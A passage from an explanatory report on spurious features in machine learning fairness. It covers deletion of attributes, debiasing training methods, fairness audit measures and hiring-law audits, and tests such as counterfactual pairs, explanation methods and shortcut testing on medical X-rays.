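Deleting an attribute can make predictions worse if that attribute makes up for poor information in the others. But Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that accuracy can fall even when the other attributes fully determine the label. This can happen when there are fewer training cases than attributes. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to find the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

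In one of their examples, three attributes determine both the value to predict, y, and the distractor, s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so y is 2 and s is 1. Without the distractor, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on the others, and the sum of their squares is 4. With the distractor, the model can also fit the case with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum of squares to 2.

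The second model predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Through the distractor, it has the right weight on z₂ but a weight with the wrong sign on z₃, although neither attribute varied in training. Two new cases show the effect:

| z₁, z₂, z₃ | True value | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Deleting s raises the squared error from 0 to 4 for people like the first case and lowers it from 16 to 4 for people like the second. Deletion therefore increases the average error only if more than three quarters of new cases are like the first.

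Khani and Liang found a similar pattern when they trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Some networks also received a separate variable stating whether the person wore earrings:

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the variable | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
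| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the variable made the results much more even but lowered average accuracy by one percentage point. The earrings remained visible in the photographs, so the networks could still have used them. The networks also learned from only 1,000 labelled pictures. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the difference between deleting and keeping the distractor shrank as the training set grew.

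The researchers replaced words such as "gay" with a placeholder in Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier to recognise toxic ones. Among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments and fell by 40 points for toxic ones. Some comments are toxic only because of the group they mention, so the deleted word was not always a distractor.

Khani and Liang recovered some of the lost accuracy by using unlabelled cases. They labelled these cases with a model that uses the distractor, then trained a second model on them without the distractor. On the lipstick task, the second model was 83.2% accurate overall and 58.7% accurate for people with earrings only. In the linear theory, however, it makes exactly the same predictions as the first model for every real case, even though changing only the distractor no longer affects its output.

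### Changing the training instead

A developer can also keep the distractor in the input and change how the model learns. Most methods for doing this require the distractor's value for the training cases, so a company that deletes sex from all its records may be unable to use them.

| Method | Cases that need a distractor label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | Finding and removing every trace |
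| Balancing the combinations | All training cases | Discarding common cases or collecting rare ones |
| Group-robust training | All training cases | Often lower average accuracy |
| Retraining the last layer | A balanced subset | Needs earlier layers that encode the discriminant |
| Adversarial removal | All training cases | A second classifier, more tuning and possible loss of useful information |

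Balancing makes every combination of label and distractor equally common, whereas the CelebA experiment described earlier discarded one combination entirely. Balancing removes the correlation between label and distractor, but Khani and Liang proved that a model may still give the distractor weight. With few training cases, that weight also depends on how similar the cases are in their other attributes. This is compatible with Fazla and Hashemi's result that no distractor dominates early training once the groups are balanced, because a distractor can have some influence without dominating.

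Group-robust training reduces the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. One version gives a group more weight whenever its loss is high. On the lipstick task, the network with the earrings variable has higher average accuracy, but the network without it has higher worst-group accuracy (59.1% compared with 33.3%). The method can fail in a large network that memorises the rare cases, because their training loss then falls to almost zero and extra weight has little effect.

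Retraining only the last layer takes less compute, since the rest of the network stays fixed. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment, this more than doubled worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy only slightly. Using a balanced subset for retraining is important, because a classifier trained on frozen embeddings without balancing can still rely on the distractors, as Mertia and colleagues found with CLIP. The quality of the earlier layers can matter just as much, since the same kind of classifier did far better with DINOv3's embeddings.

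Adversarial removal trains a network to predict the label while making the distractor hard to recover from its internal representation. In Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's version, one part of the network predicts the hiring score and another predicts sex, both from the same representation. Training improves both predictors but reverses the sign of the sex predictor's gradient before updating the layers that produce the representation, so those layers learn to make sex harder to predict.

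With the original biographies, adversarial training raised the share of deserving women found in the top 100 from 35–47% to 49–69%. For most of the embedding models, scrubbing the text alone left a smaller gap between men and women. Combining the two methods found more of the deserving applicants with eight of the nine models, but it narrowed the gap with five and widened it with four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did not check whether a newly trained classifier could still recover sex from the altered representations.

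## What a fairness audit measures, and what it misses

Deleting an attribute or changing how a model learns does not always stop a distractor from affecting people, so auditors still have to measure the results. A fairness audit can report the ratio of selection rates between groups, the difference in their error rates, or the change in output when one attribute changes. A system can look fair by one of these measures and unfair by another.

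### Three quantities

Suppose a program selects or rejects applicants from two groups, A and B. The selection ratio compares the share of each group that it selects:

selection ratio = P(selected | A) / P(selected | B)

B is the group with the higher rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Under the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit.

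The error-rate difference compares only applicants who deserve the same answer. For qualified applicants, it is

error-rate difference = P(rejected | qualified, A) − P(rejected | qualified, B)

An audit can also measure the difference between the two groups in how often the program selects unqualified applicants. The program satisfies equalized odds when this difference and the corresponding one for qualified applicants are both zero. It satisfies demographic parity when the two groups have equal overall selection rates.

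The attribute effect comes from counterfactual pairs. If f(x) is the program's output, and x₁ and x₀ are versions of one application with and without the attribute, then

attribute effect = average of f(x₁) − f(x₀)

An auditor can calculate the attribute effect by editing applications and running the program again, but the other two measures require knowing each applicant's group. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) notes that developers rarely have this information unless the law makes them collect it, and that fear of liability discourages some from measuring bias at all.

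Calculating the error-rate difference also requires knowing who was qualified, and an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Past decisions are a poor substitute if they were biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a study of age discrimination by Sariola and colleagues in which some classifiers looked unbiased by the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data.

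### How the measures come apart

Suppose a distractor cuts a qualified applicant's chance of selection from 60% to 40%. If everyone in a group is qualified and a share p carries the distractor, the group's selection rate is 0.6 − 0.2p. The first two rows of the table use this formula, and the last two rows involve no distractor.

| Situation | Selection rates | Selection ratio | Error-rate difference (qualified applicants) | Attribute effect |
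|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of each group carries the distractor | 54% and 54% | 1.00 | 0 | −20 points |
| 50% of one group and 10% of the other carry it | 50% and 58% | 0.86 | 8 points | −20 points |
| 40% of one group and 60% of the other are qualified | 38% and 52% | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| All are qualified, but one group has more excellent applicants | 75% and 90% | 0.83 | 15 points | 0 |

In the first row, the distractor harms many applicants, but comparing the groups doesn't reveal the harm because the distractor is equally common in both. In the second row, the distractor is five times as common in one group, yet the ratio still passes the four-fifths rule. Even if nobody in the favoured group has the distractor, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when more than 60% of the other group has it.

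An auditor who suspects a particular distractor can group applicants by that attribute instead of by race or sex. In both of the first two rows, this would show that the program rejects 60% of qualified applicants with the distractor and 40% of those without it.

The third row shows a disparity that no distractor causes. The program selects 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups, but it fails the four-fifths rule because the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified. Past discrimination in education or employment may have caused that difference, so the low ratio can still matter. However, removing irrelevant attributes from the program would not raise the ratio.

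A difference in error rates doesn't prove a distractor exists either. In the last row, the program selects 95% of excellent applicants and 70% of adequate ones, regardless of group. Excellent applicants make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the program wrongly rejects a larger share of the second group.

Published selection ratios are therefore hard to interpret. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also cites a study of about 400,000 candidates by researchers affiliated with the hiring platform they studied. The study reported a ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates. That ratio could come from a small difference in qualifications, but in the example above, it would also result if 30% of one group and 10% of the other carried the distractor.

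The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with typically Black names and 9.7% of those with typically White names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points and the ratio is 0.67. The same gap between rates of 56.8% and 60% would give a ratio of 0.95.

An average attribute effect can hide changes in opposite directions, as the name tests in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* showed. An auditor therefore needs to report both the average effect and the share of pairs in which the decision changed.

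### When one decision is biased

An applicant also cannot learn from averages whether a particular decision was biased. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) formally defines bias for classifiers with yes-or-no attributes. A decision f(x) is biased if f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ that differs from x only in protected attributes. A classifier is biased if at least one of its possible decisions is biased.

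One example is a college that admits applicants who have good grades and also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. The protected attributes are sex and hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich town. If he were a woman, the college would still admit him because of his hometown, and if he came from a poorer town, it would still admit him because he is male. The college would reject him if both attributes were changed, so the decision is biased, but a test that changes one attribute at a time would not detect the bias.

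Darwiche and Hirth call a minimal set of an applicant's attributes a "sufficient reason" if it guarantees the decision regardless of the applicant's other attributes. The decision on Bob has two sufficient reasons: good grades and being male, or good grades and a rich hometown. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected attribute.

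Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her grades and exam result are enough for admission, so the decision about her is unbiased. But her grades and hometown are also a sufficient reason for admission, which proves that the classifier would make a biased decision about someone else. The biased decisions are those about applicants with good grades who failed the exam, who account for 4 of the 16 possible combinations of attributes.

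Under this definition, one biased decision makes the whole classifier biased, even if it concerns a combination of attributes that no real applicant has. But if sex is the only protected attribute and a program never receives it, none of its decisions can be biased, however many proxies for sex it uses. By that standard, Facebook's Special Ad Audiences tool would have passed despite its skewed audiences. An auditor therefore has to decide which proxies to treat as protected. Darwiche and Hirth include zip code among their examples of protected attributes.

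### What unequal error rates can reveal about shortcuts

Under some conditions, a difference between groups is evidence that a classifier relies on a distractor. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a classifier counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing the attribute, and everything in the input that it affects, never changes the output. An auditor can't check this directly on ordinary data, which contain only one version of each person, but Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant classifier must satisfy a condition that the auditor can measure.

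Which condition applies depends on how the data arose:

- If the label causes the input, as when an illness changes an X-ray, an invariant classifier satisfies equalized odds.
- If the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, an invariant classifier satisfies demographic parity, provided that the attribute and the label are correlated because of a shared cause and not because of how someone selected the data.
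- If the input causes the label and the correlation does come from selecting the data, an invariant classifier satisfies equalized odds, as long as the correlation is purely spurious.

In hiring, the appropriate comparison depends on what the label records. If the label is the applicant's ability, the auditor should compare error rates, because ability affects what the CV can truthfully contain. If the label is a recruiter's opinion of the CV, the text causes the label, and selection rates may be the better comparison.

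Veitch and colleagues showed that it matters whether training penalises differences within each label or overall differences. They trained a language model to predict the scores of clothing reviews after altering the words "the" and "a" so that their form correlated with the score. Here the label causes the text. Penalising differences within each label reduced the share of predictions that changed with the form of these words to 1.4%, while penalising overall differences reduced it to 2.8% at best. In a test with natural reviews where the label again caused the text, penalising overall differences made the model more sensitive to the distractor.

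These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a classifier can satisfy equalized odds even when a name raises some women's scores and lowers others'. The theorem also assumes that any part of the input the attribute doesn't affect is related to it only in ways the causal diagram allows. In the last row of the earlier table, group membership is linked to how strong the qualified applicants are. This breaks the assumption, so error rates differ even without a distractor.

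Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a practical reason to want equal error rates when the label causes the input. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women. It rejects 12% of all qualified applicants if 90% of them are men, and 28% if 90% are women. A program that wrongly rejects 18% of qualified applicants in each group has the same error rate whatever the mix. Makar and D'Amour proved more generally that if the distribution of predicted scores for each true label is the same in both groups, a change in the correlation between group and label cannot change the average loss.

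They also proved that the best classifier with this stability usually violates demographic parity. If one group really has more positive cases, an accurate classifier that ignores irrelevant attributes will give that group more positive predictions. An auditor who insists on equal selection rates would then have to accept a less accurate classifier.

Makar and D'Amour tested this on chest X-rays, using training data in which 90% of patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network performed best when the test data had the same mix, but got worse quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. A network trained to be stable under such changes did worse on the original mix and better on the mixes that differed most from it. It also came closer to equalized odds than a network trained directly for equalized odds. Makar and D'Amour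 attribute this to unstable estimates in the direct method, which has to compare the sexes separately within each label in small batches of data.

### Neutral because it cannot judge

All three measures can give a good result for a program that does its job badly. On average, a program that selects half of all applicants at random has a selection ratio of 1, no error-rate difference and no attribute effect, but it also rejects half of the qualified applicants. An audit therefore needs to report the error rates as well as the difference between groups.

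*Fairness Is Not Enough* tested thirteen versions of eight consumer chatbots from 2025 for this problem. Grok-fast seemed the most neutral. Its average scores for the two better-qualified applicants were the same with and without a name, for every combination of race and sex. For the underqualified applicant, adding a name lowered the average score by 0.6 to 4.8 points out of 100, depending on the group.

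A second experiment tested whether the chatbots could match applicants to jobs. Each chatbot scored the three nameless CVs for all three jobs, including the two that each applicant had not applied for. The results for a human resources job were:

| CV | ChatGPT-fast | Grok-fast |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call centre manager applying for a fraud prevention job | 61 | 92 |
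| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Across all three jobs, whether the CV matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT-fast's scores and none of the variation in Grok-fast's. Kevin Webster, who ran the study, calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a system looks fair because it hardly distinguishes between applicants.

Webster then wrote two CVs for a restaurant or hotel worker applying to be a finance director. One was well written and contained nothing about finance. The other used financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok-fast gave the first CV 15 points and the second 92. ChatGPT-fast and Gemini-fast gave both low scores.

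The low score of 15 shows that Grok-fast could reject some unsuitable applicants, so "no discernment" is too strong. It seems to have responded to business vocabulary, which all three original CVs probably contained. Financial terms can correlate with financial skill, but in the absurd CV they were a distractor that a test of names alone could not detect. Webster tested free chatbots rather than commercial hiring systems, and newer models have since replaced those versions.

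### What the rules measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have had the tool audited for bias within the past year and to notify candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders*, 2023). An independent auditor calculates selection ratios, and the employer publishes them on its website (DCI Consulting, *NYC Local Law 144*). The department has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

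The law covers only the selection ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit" to "bias audit" because the audits measure one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. They do not measure error rates or attribute effects, and the law sets no minimum ratio. A tool with the distractor in the earlier example could therefore have a ratio of 1.00 or 0.86 and remain in use.

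Under the city's rules, an audit of a tool that produces scores compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences near the cutoff an employer uses. If an employer interviews only the top 10%, people whom a distractor moves from the top 5% to just inside the top 20% lose an interview but still score above the median.

Many tools also fall outside the law, which applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can avoid the law by giving human managers that role. But human involvement is a weak safeguard against distractors. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites an experiment in which about 60% of participants who saw a biased hiring algorithm did not recognise the bias, even when the researchers asked them about it.

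Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while DCWP had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DCWP agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). By November 2026, the department had more money and staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated employment tools in preparation for tougher enforcement.

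The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so they need a formal assessment and continued monitoring. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and state how accurate the system is. An assessment could include any of the three quantities, but the Act does not prescribe one or set a threshold. *Fairness Is Not Enough* argues that neither the Act nor Local Law 144 fully specifies how to test whether a system can tell relevant qualifications from irrelevant ones. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

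American discrimination law depends more on causes. Xiang explains that the statutes prohibit decisions made "because of" a protected characteristic. Courts can also hold an employer liable for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Such a claim usually starts with selection ratios, but the Supreme Court has required a causal connection between the practice and the disparity, at least in housing cases. An attribute effect could help show what caused a disparity, although a test of names would not detect the influence of other proxies.

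The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may clarify how these principles apply to hiring software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminated. In the same month, a federal memo argued that enforcing the rule against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. If that view prevails, a low selection ratio will carry less legal weight, and evidence that a protected characteristic changed the decision will matter more.

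## Which tests can find the sensitivity before deployment

A developer or employer can test for distractors before a program makes decisions about real applicants. The simplest tests require only the ability to run the program. Others require cases with known labels, the model's weights, or the training data and the ability to retrain the model.

### Counterfactual pairs

To test a named attribute, a tester submits counterfactual pairs, two versions of an application that differ only in that attribute, and calculates the attribute's average effect and the share of pairs in which the decision changed. The tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant is qualified, because both versions should get the same decision.

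Pairs that get the same decision twice carry no information about which version the program favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* therefore used McNemar's test, which counts only the other pairs. If b pairs favour the White name and c favour the Black name, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives 186.

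A tester can also calculate in advance how many pairs to prepare. Let p be the share of pairs with differing decisions and δ the gap between the two selection rates, both as proportions. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of pairs is about

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − δ²))² / δ²

| Share of pairs with differing decisions | Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
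| 5.8% | 2.12 points | 1,000 |
| 5.8% | 0.40 points | 28,400 |
| 16% | 2.12 points | 2,800 |

The top row uses the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo. Detecting a gap of 0.4 points, the size the study found for Grok-4.1-fast, takes 28 times as many pairs as that. The study had 24,024 pairs, and its Grok result was significant before correcting for the fourteen models tested, but not after. With that correction, detecting even the 2.12-point gap in the top row would take about 1,800 pairs.

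Small audits can detect only very lopsided effects. If an audit has 200 pairs and the decisions differ in 5.8% of them, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 4.7 points, so nearly all the decisions that differ would have to favour the same group. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs for each job posting, and pairs from the same posting are likely to resemble one another, but adjusting for this did not change its conclusions.

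### When the same input gives different answers

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so two versions of a CV can get different decisions even if the name has no effect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* avoided this by making each model always choose its most probable answer. But Ul Haq and colleagues point out that the GPT-6 models they tested accept only the default amount of randomness when reasoning is switched on, so this method is not always available.

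Each model labelled every CV as suitable or unsuitable in seven runs on identical text. GPT-6 Luna's label differed from its most common label for that CV 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.7% for JEV. At Luna's rate, two runs on the same CV could disagree up to 11% of the time. An auditor who changed the name on a CV and ran each version once might attribute all of these disagreements to the name.

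Running the unchanged applications several times shows how often decisions differ without any edit. This random variation does not favour either group on average, but it makes a real gap harder to detect. The last row of the table shows the effect if random variation raises the share of differing decisions from 5.8% to 16%. Averaging several runs of each version reduces this variation.

A program like Laya always gives the same output for the same input, but any edit changes the output. The tester therefore also needs a harmless edit for comparison, such as a changed line break.

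Counterfactual pairs reveal sensitivity only to attributes the tester thought to change. They also work poorly for attributes that are hard to edit. Replacing a name takes seconds, but making a chest X-ray look like an older patient's requires an artificial image, which may differ from the original in other ways.

### Accuracy on rare combinations

A tester who cannot edit the attribute can instead compare different people, using test cases that record both the true label and the attribute. The tester then measures the program's accuracy on each combination of label and attribute. Reliance on a distractor should lower accuracy on the worst-performing combination.

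Rare combinations of attributes appear in few test cases. If a program gets 80% of 60 cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 680 cases. If the combination makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample would need about 68,000 people to include that many.

A shortage of cases from rare groups also affects attempts to repair a model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods of correcting image classifiers. They kept the spurious correlation in the validation data, which developers use to choose between models and settings. The rare groups had so few validation cases that these choices became unreliable.

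Low accuracy on one combination, like other differences in error rates, does not prove that the program relies on a distractor. The comparison also covers only recorded attributes.

### Explanation methods and distractors nobody suspected

Explanation methods seem to offer a way around this limit, because they are meant to show what a model used even if the tester had no particular attribute in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

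- Feature attribution gives each pixel a score for its importance to the prediction and displays the scores as a heat map.
- Concept activation measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the user defines, such as the presence of a hospital tag.
- Training point ranking lists the training cases that most influenced a prediction.

The researchers planted a distractor, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in the training images for one label. They then added it to test images that the model had assigned to other labels. They counted the model as reliant on the distractor if this moved more than 85% of those images to the distractor's label, and used it as a normal model if this moved fewer than 10%. This check is itself a counterfactual test, and it works because the researchers knew what they had planted.

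Heat maps found the tag when it was in the picture, but they also highlighted it for models that ignored it. On a scale where 1 means that a heat map highlights only the tag, the four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on dog photographs for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. A heat map centred on the tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it. The scores differed somewhat more on hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored it.

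If nobody suspects a distractor, the tester may have only images without it. On hand X-rays without the distractor, three of the four methods gave heat maps that differed between models that relied on it and normal models. Their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But a tester with a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a distractor were:

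| Explanation | Not told about possible distractors | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people less confident, but only those given both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty classifier. Concept activation also missed the blurred background when the researchers tested for it directly. It found the tag and the stripes only because someone had named the right concept first.

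*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. But a method's explanations can differ measurably between faulty and sound models without helping a person recognise a faulty model.

Some later methods locate distractors more precisely. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of training images. As the patch became more common, more of the pixels the method rated most important fell inside it. But the test images contained the patch, so the experiment shows only that the method can confirm a suspected distractor. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a stricter check, increasing the shortcut in eleven steps from 0% to 100%. If an explanation method tracks what the model uses, the importance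 it gives to the images' real content should fall as the model relies more on the shortcut.

### Searching for failing subgroups

Software can also search for groups of test cases, often called slices, on which a model has a high error rate. The search uses the cases' true labels and the model's predictions. Some methods group cases by recorded attributes, and others by how close together they lie in the model's internal representation. The groups found may point to an attribute nobody had suspected.

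A search over many groups of test cases will find some on which the model does badly by chance. If a model is 90% accurate and the search forms 1,000 random groups of 50 cases, the model will score 80% or less on about 25 of them. A tester therefore needs new cases to confirm a finding. The search will also miss a distractor if the test data contain none of the combinations of features in which it misleads the model.

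Finding a group of images that a classifier really does fail on doesn't explain why it fails. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that the errors might come from one distractor, from several, or from a lack of useful evidence in the images. One remedy is to group the heat maps instead of the images, as a method called SpRAy does. In 2019, SpRAy revealed that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label groups automatically, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small.

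Achara and colleagues add two comparison models to locate a shortcut. Their method has four steps:

1. Take training data in which the sensitive attribute is roughly balanced. Train one model on them to predict the label and another to predict the attribute.
2. Divide each test image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to the audited model and to each comparison model.
3. Subtract from the audited model's ranking, and from the attribute model's, whatever the balanced model's ranking predicts. Then correlate what remains.
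4. Group images in which the same squares contribute to this correlation.

A high correlation means that the audited model attends to regions that help identify the attribute and that the balanced model does not account for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which combined the rankings for the whole dataset and tested the result statistically. Combining the rankings can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

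Achara and colleagues tested five datasets, including CelebA, Waterbirds and chest X-rays, and found that a single dataset could contain several distinct patterns. Some groups contained a large share of the model's errors, so an auditor could inspect those images first. Dampening the shortcut regions inside the model while amplifying the relevant ones generally narrowed the performance gaps. The method shows where a suspected shortcut lies and whom it affects, but the tester has to name the sensitive attribute before training the comparison models, so the method would miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

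### Retraining to see whether fairness changes

A tester who can retrain the model can change a suspected cause and observe the effect. Dasgupta and colleagues did this by changing which combinations the training data contained. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed how much information about age a network kept. If the network uses age as a shortcut, its fairness should change with the amount of age information it keeps.

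They studied chest X-rays and the diagnosis of effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Age is a difficult case because it can affect the risk of disease as well as the appearance of the image, so a model may have good reason to use it. Their test works as follows:

1. Build a network with a shared part and two outputs, one for effusion and one for age.
2. During training, multiply the age output's gradient by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared part. A positive factor makes the shared part keep more information about age, and a negative one makes it keep less.
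3. Freeze the shared part and train a new linear predictor of age on it. The larger its average error, the less information about age remains.
4. Measure how much the effusion error rates change with the patient's age.
5. Repeat this for many factors and correlate the age error from step 3 with the unfairness from step 4.

The researchers used 25 factors with five training runs each, which gave 125 networks. They also removed some patients from the training data to make one version in which age and effusion were more closely linked and another in which they were hardly linked at all:

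| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut. The test therefore detected the shortcut when the researchers had strengthened it and found none after they had removed its source. Ordinary performance measures did not reveal the shortcut. Networks trained on the biased data were slightly better at ranking patients with effusion above those without it, scoring 0.901 against 0.882 for networks trained on the original data.

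Checking whether a network encodes age would not have been enough to find the sensitivity. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in diagnosing an enlarged heart. Some of the networks that kept less information about race were fairer and just as accurate. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the acne model encoded age strongly and did worse for older people. Yet its fairness did not depend significantly on how much information about age it kept. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may contain too few of them, and removing information about age from the network would not fix either problem.

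The acne result is less conclusive than it may appear, because its correlation of −0.18 was close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The test shows whether fairness depends on the encoding, but it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It requires patients' demographic data, enough cases in each group, and a wide range of encoding strengths.

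### Fairness at a new hospital

A model that passes a test at one hospital may still fail it at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and several methods of removing shortcuts. They then tested the networks on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

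On the Boston data, networks that encoded more demographic information also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays and 0.59 for sex in detecting collapsed lungs. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues, who found that encoding was a poor guide when they compared networks trained on different data. Both studies found that encoding could matter among networks trained on the same data.

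Several methods closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy. Overall accuracy carried over well to other places, but the improvement in fairness often did not. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relationship was positive but weak.

One network trained in California wrongly declared ill men and women healthy at almost the same rate on Californian images. On images from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Makar and D'Amour's guarantee for equal error rates covers a change in the link between group and diagnosis, but a new hospital may also have different scanners and patients.

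Yang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a network using Boston data alone. Among sufficiently accurate networks, those chosen for encoding the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than those chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. Similarly, a vendor's audit of hiring software on one company's applicants may not apply to another's. Nobody has shown that the same selection rule works for CVs.

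The concern remains with newer medical models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a model that can diagnose many conditions from chest X-rays. The model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists' gaps. It also encoded more information about race than radiologists could extract from the images. By Brown and colleagues' standard, this encoding makes a racial shortcut possible but does not prove that the model uses one.

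### Models that differ only by chance

Two models trained in the same way on the same data can be equally accurate and still rely on a distractor to different degrees. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Chance details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

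They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine such chance details. For each profession, such as doctor, the researchers calculated

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

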